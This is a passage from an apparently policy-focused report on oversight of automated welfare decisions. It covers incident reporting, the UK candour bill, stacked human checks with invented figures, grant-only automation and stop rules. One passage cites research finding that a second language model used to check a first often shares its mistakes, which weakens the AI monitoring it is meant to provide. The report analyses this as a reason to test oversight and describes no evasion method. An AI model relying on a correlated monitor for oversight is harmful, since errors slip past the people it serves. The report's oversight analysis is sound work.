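Contacting claimants first might prevent only 48 of the 60, but it would also catch mistakes whose causes nobody has discovered. It costs more, though. If the council correctly suspends 500 payments a month and contacting claimants delays each suspension by two weeks, it pays out another £130,000, only some of which it will recover. The director might reasonably change the software at once and require contact only when the wage data contradict what the claimant reported.

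If the investigator learns that the team manager deleted complaints about double filings before an inspection, he should refer the deletion to a separate disciplinary process. He should have told everyone before the interviews that he would refer any evidence of concealment in this way.

### Mapping a system before anyone comes to harm

Leveson's method can also be used before anything goes wrong. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, diagram who and what exercises control, identify potentially unsafe actions, and describe how each could lead to a loss. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to Avola, a program that helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare. Avola applies rules taken from the law, and caseworkers make the final decision.

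The researchers started with the city's public algorithm register, which was incomplete. For example, it recorded that the city had assessed the effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but not what it found. They then held interviews or workshops with eight people: four from the city, two from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. Six of them corrected and extended a draft map in three-hour sessions.

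De Troya and colleagues used the combined map to write scenarios that follow one mistake through the system. Suppose an official database holds outdated information about a claimant, so Avola wrongly finds her ineligible. The caseworker accepts the result because he thinks the program simply applies the law. She complains, and her complaint goes back to the same caseworker. If nobody compares it with other complaints, the developers never hear about the fault. The ombudsman asks how the city tested the program, but the city's documents mention "legal tests" without describing them.

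The researchers also found that the city did not track error rates for Avola. In answer to the rights assessment's question about error measures, staff had written that error happens but is "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

The study did not check whether any of these possible scenarios had occurred or whether mapping reduced errors. No claimants or developers took part. The ombudsman's staff had doubts about the method because their work concerns what happens to a person, and the map showed only one human contact, between the citizen and the caseworker. Still, a few hours of mapping gave the city useful questions. The city could start by counting Avola's errors and grouping complaints by cause.

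Segeren's master's thesis, *Governing Algorithmic Systems in the Social Domain* (2024), applied the same method to two Dutch social security agencies. It identified risks from rules that fit people's lives badly, from data that agencies reuse for different purposes, and from citizens' mistaken ideas about what the software does. Maria's suspension is an example of the risk of reusing data, since the tax authority's data were good enough for annual tax but not for monthly benefits.

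A map can't help much if leaders already know about the danger. The Australian government's lawyers had found Robodebt's central fault without one.

### Does learning make services safer?

Aviation has the most famous reporting system. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots.

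The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

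Flying has become much safer since then, but aircraft, warning systems and training have improved too, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from reporting. There is better evidence that protecting people makes them report. Denmark passed a law in 2001 that made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected them from punishment, except in cases such as gross negligence. According to a 2004 report by the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry safety group, reports rose from about 15 in the year before the law to 980 in its first year. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from about 15 a year to 40 or 50. Controllers had probably left many of these incidents unreported before the law, because the actual number is unlikely to have tripled.

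Amy Edmondson found something similar in hospitals in a study published in 1996. She compared leadership and medication errors in eight units over six months, expecting the better-led units to have fewer errors. Detected errors ranged from about 2 to 24 per 1,000 patient-days, and the better-led units tended to have more. A researcher who didn't know the error rates observed the units and found that staff talked about mistakes more openly in those with high rates.

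Edmondson concluded that nurses in the better-led units were more willing to reveal errors. The study covered eight units, which is too few to be sure of this, and nobody knew the true error rates. But the result is a good reason not to rank benefits offices by the number of mistakes their staff report, because an office could improve its rank by reporting fewer of them.

Investigations have a weaker record than reporting. In 2020, Martin-Delgado and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of root cause analysis, which hospitals have commonly used to investigate serious incidents. Only two studies established to any extent that it had made patients safer. Poor recommendations may be one reason. Hibbert and colleagues examined 1,137 recommendations from 227 hospital investigations in the Australian state of Victoria and rated only 8 percent as strong. They rated nearly half as weak, a category that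 includes training and reminders. The investigation into Maria's case could also end in a weak recommendation, such as a memo telling officials to be more careful.

NHS England published its Patient Safety Incident Response Framework in 2022, partly to address such problems. The previous rules required hospitals to investigate every serious incident. Hospitals now choose which incidents to study in depth, look at the whole system of work, and involve patients and families. Evaluations have mainly examined how hospitals introduced the framework, and have used methods such as interviews and analysis of hospitals' plans. These methods can show whether staff understand the new approach, but not whether fewer patients come to harm.

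The best experiment involved food safety inspectors. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, reported in 2017 on a trial in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. The health department randomly assigned half of its inspectors to peer review for more than four months. Pairs visited the same restaurants, recorded violations separately and then discussed their differences. They disagreed roughly 60 percent of the time. The department used these disagreements to write guidance and plan weekly training.

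Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups did alone. Peer review increased the number of recorded violations by 17 to 19 percent and seemed to make inspectors more consistent. The trial can't separate the effect of the joint visits from that of the training, and inspectors who record more violations aren't necessarily more accurate. But random assignment makes the trial much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison.

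Peer review among inspectors may have achieved more than quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals because each inspector argued with a colleague about what they had both just seen, instead of hearing from a separate office.

None of these studies tested automated public decisions. No published trial seems to have compared blame-focused and learning-focused responses to errors in such decisions, or measured whether protected reporting reduces wrongful refusals. An agency could adapt Ho's design by having pairs of caseworkers in randomly chosen offices judge the same software recommendations and discuss any disagreements. Independent auditors could later check a random sample of decisions from all the offices without knowing which offices had taken part.

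### Leaders, victims and unread reports

Saying "the system failed" can be very convenient for the people who run the system. Dobbe acknowledges that people sometimes misread system safety as a way to shift accountability away from humans. Even a correct systemic explanation can help a minister, as one helped Scott Morrison in the corruption inquiry into Robodebt.

Senior people create most latent conditions, so the method, used properly, should lead investigators to them. This is why the table of Maria's case includes the director. But a director who appoints the investigator and sets the terms of the investigation can keep herself out of the table. After serious harm, someone outside the agency should make those decisions.

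The substitution test also gives leaders less protection than it may seem to. Most officials would have approved Maria's suspension, given what was on the screen. A senior official who receives legal advice that a scheme is unlawful, and hides it from the people deciding whether to go ahead, can't use the same defence. The test protects only honest mistakes, even if many of her colleagues would also have hidden the advice.

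Victims have a different complaint, because an investigation may take a year and Maria owes rent now. An agency can partly address this by paying for the harm as soon as it confirms the error, without waiting to find out who was at fault. New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries without regard to fault since 1974. Until 2005, though, patients often had to show that a health professional had made an error, which set them against the staff who knew what had happened. New Zealand then dropped that requirement for most injuries caused by treatment. In return, people generally can't sue for compensation for injuries the scheme covers.

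Benefits agencies could do this more easily than hospitals because they usually owe a definite sum. The council could pay Maria's arrears immediately, add £50 for each week of delay, and let her claim more if she lost her home, all without taking away her right to sue. But money won't satisfy someone who wants the responsible officials to answer for what they did, which is another reason to keep a disciplinary process for recklessness and concealment.

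Staff may also stop reporting if nothing happens afterwards. Dobbe lists lack of follow-up among the common reasons people don't use reporting systems, along with confusing forms and fear that someone will use the report against them. By the late 2010s, the NHS's national system was receiving around two million reports a year, far more than specialists could read closely. Inquiry reports can also have little effect. In Australian aged care, two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations changed little.

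Public deadlines can make reports harder to ignore. When a coroner in England or Wales warns an organisation that others may die unless it acts, the organisation has 56 days to say what it will do or why it will do nothing. A benefits agency could publish every recommendation with a responsible manager's name and a deadline, then check a year later whether the error had become rarer, since a reply alone doesn't show that anything has changed.

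Reports should also go to a body with no power over the reporter's career, as they do in American aviation. Confidentiality is harder to protect in a small office. If only one team handles foster carers, a report about foster carers identifies the team even without a name. The agency therefore needs a rule against retaliation as well as a promise of confidentiality.

### Britain's proposed duty of candour

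Protected reporting encourages people to volunteer the truth, but a British bill would require public officials to tell it by imposing a duty of candour. The bill is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 crush at a Sheffield football stadium that killed 97 Liverpool supporters. A 2012 inquiry found that the police had covered up their own mistakes and blamed the fans, according to Associated Press' *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* (2026).

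The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe a two-stage duty. Officials and public authorities would have to come forward if they thought their actions, or information they held, might be relevant to an inquiry or investigation. They would then have to provide whatever the investigators required, even if it made them look bad. Breaching the duty could be a crime.

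The bill would also make it an offence for someone to mislead the public intentionally or recklessly if they knew or should have known that their conduct was seriously improper. It would require every public authority to have a code of ethics that covers candour.

Private suppliers could also have to comply. Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill* quotes an example from the explanatory notes based on the Post Office Horizon scandal, in which prosecutors relied on faulty accounting software to convict innocent people who ran post offices. In a similar case, a contractor could fall under the duty if defects in its software seriously affected the public. In a case like Michigan's, this could help investigators find out what a supplier knew about its program.

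The House of Commons unanimously approved the Public Office (Accountability) Bill in July 2026, and the Associated Press expected the House of Lords to approve it within weeks. On 26 November, the UK Parliament's page still listed it as a bill, with the latest version dated 21 October. Nobody has to comply with it until it becomes law and its provisions take effect.

The bill is largely consistent with a just culture because it punishes concealment rather than the original mistake. But the threat of prosecution could make officials call a lawyer before they speak to an investigator, or write less down. The Danish aviation law encouraged openness by protecting people who came forward. Britain would need similar protection for early reports within agencies to learn of errors before they became disasters.

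The scope of the duty is a more immediate problem for people on benefits. When the bill left the Commons, the duty covered public inquiries, including those without statutory powers, and coroners' investigations. A wrongly stopped benefit usually leads to a complaint or an appeal, and rarely to an inquiry or a coroner's investigation. The Public Law Project's *Public Office Bill HoC Report Briefing* (2026) recommended also covering investigations by ombudsmen, commissioners and inspectorates, so that officials would reveal recurring problems sooner. Ministers could extend the duty to other kinds of investigation by regulation.

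The Robodebt case supports the Public Law Project's recommendation because a senior official misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman while the scheme was still running. In Britain, ombudsmen have other legal powers to obtain evidence, but the new duty would not apply to their investigations unless Parliament or ministers extended it.

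## How should the checks be combined for one service?

A tribunal can correct a wrong refusal that a reviewer let through, and an audit can find a fault in decisions that nobody appealed. But a second check helps only if it catches what the first one missed. The following example uses an invented benefit and invented numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic.

### An invented rent benefit

Suppose a rent benefit pays £100 a week and 100,000 people apply each year. Software proposes 80,000 grants and 20,000 refusals, and 4,000 of the refusals are wrong.

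Reviewers correct half of the wrong refusals, leaving 2,000. A tenth of those people appeal and 70 percent of them win, which corrects 140 more and leaves 1,860. Auditors then find a shared cause behind half of the rest, and the agency reopens those cases, leaving 930. Review leaves 50 percent of the errors it meets, appeals leave 93 percent and the audit leaves 50 percent, so

4,000 × 0.5 × 0.93 × 0.5 = 930

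Reordering the checks would change how long people wait, but not the total. A reviewer might correct a refusal in two weeks. Someone who depends on the audit might wait a year, by which time the agency would owe her £5,200.

Now suppose the reviewers are rushed and correct only a tenth of the errors. That leaves 3,600 errors after review, 3,348 after appeals and 1,674 after the audit. The later checks correct more cases than before, but they don't make up for the poor review. The number of people whose cases aren't corrected until the audit also rises, from 930 to 1,674.

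In a third version, the reviewers are as good as in the first, but half of the 4,000 errors occur because the software wrongly counts student loans as income. The reviewers, the tribunal and the auditors all misread the law in the same way, so they correct none of those 2,000 refusals. They reduce the other 2,000 errors to 465, which leaves 2,465 in total.

| Wrong refusals remaining | First version | Rushed reviewers | Shared legal mistake |
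|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by the software | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| After review | 2,000 | 3,600 | 3,000 |
| After appeals | 1,860 | 3,348 | 2,930 |
| After audit | 930 | 1,674 | 2,465 |

The agency would think that only 465 wrong refusals remained, because its auditors would record the other 2,000 as correct. The Dutch tax authority and the country's highest administrative court both made this kind of mistake for years by reading the childcare law as all or nothing.

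A lawyer who caught the mistake before launch would prevent 2,000 wrongful refusals, more than the 1,535 that the three checks together correct. But Robodebt went ahead despite a similar warning from lawyers, so the agency should have to publish its legal advice.

### Checks that miss the same cases

Multiplying the checks' miss rates gives the share of cases they all miss only if their misses are unrelated. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) uses the example of a person who spots 80 percent of hazards and an AI system that spots 70 percent. If their misses are unrelated, 6 percent of hazards get past both. If the AI system misses everything that the person misses, 20 percent get past both, the same as with the person alone.

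The two checks often miss the same errors, because some errors are harder for everyone to catch. Suppose half of the rent benefit's 4,000 errors are obvious, such as a mistyped wage, and half are obscure. Reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the obscure ones, or half overall. Auditors working alone would catch the same share of each kind. Multiplying the two miss rates gives 1,000 errors that survive both checks. But the reviewers leave the auditors 200 obvious errors and 1,800 obscure ones. The auditors catch 180 of each, so 1,640 errors survive.

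Software engineers found decades ago that people working independently still make correlated mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed this by testing 27 programs that students had written separately from the same specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites their result, along with a model by Eckhardt and Lee in which the correlation comes from inputs that are hard for everyone.

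Having a second language model check the first may not avoid the problem, because both may make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that the more capable models in its tests made more similar mistakes. Those models are now old, but an agency should still test a new pair for shared mistakes before relying on it.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes such a test for doctors and language models, based on how often both err on the same case. It is still a proposal. A benefits agency could adapt it by giving reviewers and auditors the same 100 wrong refusals to judge separately. If each group misses 50 and their misses are unrelated, both will miss about 25 of the same cases. With the obvious and obscure errors above, both would miss 41. In that case, hiring more auditors of the same kind would help less than having the existing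 ones phone claimants, which would give them information the reviewers never had.

### Let software grant but not refuse

The agency could let the software approve claims but have an official decide every refusal. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, has a similar rule, and its tools neither refuse applications nor recommend refusal. The Government of Canada's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that one tool approves eligibility for the most routine requests to extend a visit and sends the rest to officers.

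The main argument for this rule is that the agency loses money when a claim is wrongly granted, while the claimant loses it when a claim is wrongly refused. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) compares six American systems and argues that who pays for errors largely determines whether a system supports people or controls them. The agency's losses can still be large. If 2 percent of the rent benefit's 80,000 grants are wrong, 1,600 people who don't qualify could receive a total of £8.3 million in a year.

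The agency therefore has to check approvals too. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) describes having officers fully review a share of the applications the system would approve.

The main objection is that an officer who receives a file may assume the software found something wrong with it. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on a study that found automated sorting shapes outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal, a finding supported by immigration lawyers' experience. According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, the department trains officers on what it means when a tool has not approved an application. The department could also mix the approvals it sends for checking into the ordinary queue without labels, so officers would know that the tool had approved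 some of their files.

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) applies a similar rule to humanitarian aid. Its software ranks possible aid packages for households and builds a queue for a person to review, but "may not reject anyone on its own". In a demonstration with invented households, 272,508 needed help and the budget covered 109,650. The other 162,858 got nothing, although the software had rejected nobody.

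The order of the queue also mattered. Nowak reports that 616 of the 1,000 households that scored highest for need got no package, mainly because they were larger and cost more to help. He has not yet trained the model on real data.

A benefit that people are legally entitled to shouldn't run out of money in this way, but the agency can run out of staff time. If officials never reach the bottom of the queue, the people there get no benefit and no decision to appeal. The rule that software may not refuse a claim therefore needs to include a deadline for the official's decision.

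### Keep paying until a person confirms

Eligible people can lose support when an agency stops payments first. In a 2024 pilot, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, used travel data to find people still claiming Child Benefit after leaving the country. When it began the first rollout in August 2025, it dropped the pilot's check of payroll records. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants by October, and more than 8,000 eligible people lost payments without warning.

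HMRC restored the payroll check within weeks after the problems emerged. Since March 2026 it has given people a month to prove their eligibility before it suspends payments. By April it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation.

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, and paying the suspended claimants for four more weeks would have used up little of that. Child Benefit for two children was £43.30 a week in 2025–26, so if every suspended claimant had two children, the extra payments would have cost about £4.1 million, even if no claimant had been eligible.

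The case is weaker for the rent benefit. If review takes four weeks and the agency pays all 20,000 people in the meantime, it spends £8 million, including £6.4 million on people who don't qualify. Unless it recovers some of that, the policy is worthwhile only if leaving an eligible person without £100 does more than four times as much harm as paying £100 to an ineligible one. That is plausible for a tenant who signed a lease counting on the payment, but less clear for new applicants, some of whom are destitute while others have savings.

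The agency could therefore keep paying existing recipients until an official confirms that payments should stop, and start paying new applicants provisionally if a decision takes more than, say, 14 days. In a 2025 report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban similarly say agencies should consider presuming that people qualify when staff can't review decisions in time.

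Wrongful payments can also harm the people who receive them. Someone who wrongly receives £100 a week for 40 weeks may have to repay £4,000. The agency could promise not to reclaim provisional payments from people who answered honestly. That promise would tempt some people to apply just to get a few weeks' money, so the agency should decide most claims before the deadline.

### Choose which refusals get a full check

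If officials decide all 20,000 refusals, they won't have time to phone an employer about each one. Suppose they can check 5,000 fully and the rest briefly. A random 5,000 would include about 1,000 of the wrong refusals. If the software also scores how doubtful each case is, the 5,000 most doubtful cases might include 2,500 of the wrong refusals.

Systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test called READY in which two systems were only 0.3 percentage points apart in accuracy. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. An agency that compares only accuracy could buy the one that needs more review.

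Selecting doubtful cases is a poor way to find a wrong legal rule, because a wrong rule can still give a clear answer. The agency could set aside 500 of the 5,000 full checks for refusals chosen at random from those not selected as doubtful. These 500 checks would include up to about 200 fewer wrong refusals than 500 checks of doubtful cases, but they could reveal errors that the doubt score doesn't flag. The people doing the random checks should work from the law, not from the reviewers' manual.

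### Limit the caseload, and count the cost of waiting

If a full check takes 48 minutes and a brief one takes 12, the 5,000 full checks and 15,000 brief ones take 7,000 hours a year. That is the work of seven officials who each spend 1,000 hours a year on reviews. At £50,000 each, the officials cost £350,000.

Reviewers' mistakes may cost more than their salaries. If they wrongly overturn 5 percent of the 16,000 correct refusals, 800 people who don't qualify could receive £4.2 million in a year. Including these payments, review would cost about £2,250 for each of the 2,000 wrongful refusals it corrects, which is less than half of a year's benefit.

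If the software proposes 30,000 refusals the next year and there are still seven officials, they must spend a third less time on each case or leave a third of the cases undecided. A caseload limit protects the quality of review but lengthens the queue, so it has to come with money for more staff or with provisional payments. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say staff numbers should rise with the caseload. They warn agencies to be extremely cautious about adopting AI without enough people to oversee it in the long term, and they expect the cost of oversight to offset some of the hoped-for savings.

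Slow human decisions also do harm. Suppose the agency also required officials to approve all 80,000 grants, and this made the 78,400 recipients who qualify wait six weeks each, or about 470,000 weeks in total. By comparison, the 930 people whose wrongful refusals survive all three checks lose about 48,000 weeks of benefit in a year. A late payment does less harm than one that never comes, but some of the 78,400 would fall behind on their rent. For routine grants, human approval could easily do more harm than it prevents.

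### Fix the stopping point before launch

Once a system is running, its managers can point to savings, while the harm is spread among people they never meet. The Michigan agency switched off MiDAS's automated fraud findings within two years of launch, but victims got redress slowly. Dedyaev writes that starting MiDAS took one administrative decision, while reversing it took nine years and a US$20 million settlement; the nine years reflect the wait for redress. A rule written before launch could have stopped the automated findings sooner.

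After review, 2,000 of the 18,000 rent benefit refusals, or 11 percent, are wrong. Suppose auditors check 300 refusals at random each month, and the software must stop proposing refusals if more than 45 are wrong. If the error rate stayed at 11 percent, chance variation in the sample would trigger the rule in only about one month in a hundred. If reviewers began correcting only a tenth of the errors, 18 percent of refusals would be wrong, and the chance of triggering the rule in the first month would be more than 90 percent.

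These odds assume that auditors recognise the errors. In the version with the shared legal mistake, auditors would record an error rate of about 5 percent, so the system would look better than usual. The agency therefore needs a second rule that stops the software if a court or tribunal finds that it misapplies the law.

The right limit depends on what would replace the software. If officials working alone get 13 percent of refusals wrong, stopping the software when it gets 12 percent wrong would raise the error rate. The agency could also let the software keep granting claims while officials take over the rest, so that most applicants would notice no delay. A fault that affects only a small group, such as foster carers, might not push the overall error rate past the limit, so the agency may need separate limits for some groups.

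HMRC could have used such a rule. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that 54 percent of the matches HMRC investigated in the pilot involved ineligible claimants, but only 38 percent did in the first rollout. After the pilot, HMRC could have decided to pause if the share fell below half. It would then have needed to complete a first batch of enquiries before suspending thousands more people. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had not formally assessed the risks of its decisions, and told it to be clear about how much risk it would accept.

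A limit also gives managers a reason to want fewer errors on record, so the auditors should not report to them.

### Name the person who can stop it

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that human oversight depends on whether an institution can slow, challenge and stop a system, not on whether a person is involved in the process. In Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch scandal, the lawyers who saw the problem could only give advice.

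For the rent benefit, the head of audit could have the power to suspend automated refusals for ten working days without anyone's consent. To restart them sooner, the agency's director would have to publish her reasons. An unelected auditor could disrupt a policy that ministers had approved, so the suspension should be short. He might also hesitate for fear of blame, so the error limit should take effect automatically, leaving him to decide only about problems that it doesn't cover.

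Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also want a body of people who receive or apply for benefits to have formal powers. If the body can't approve or reject systems itself, they say it should be able to get information from agencies and contractors. Claimants know things that staff don't, such as whether a database record is really theirs, so they are likely to notice errors that reviewers and auditors miss. Serving on the body takes time, and their report recommends paying members without counting the money against their benefits. They base their advice partly on a workshop with advocates, officials and benefit recipients, and acknowledge that research hasn't established which oversight methods work best in benefits programs.

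The power to stop the software is useful only if someone can decide claims without it. If the agency has let go of everyone who knows how, turning off the software will also stop new payments. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that staff be able to switch quickly to a human-only process. The agency could rehearse the switch twice a year by having officials decide a day's claims with the software turned off.
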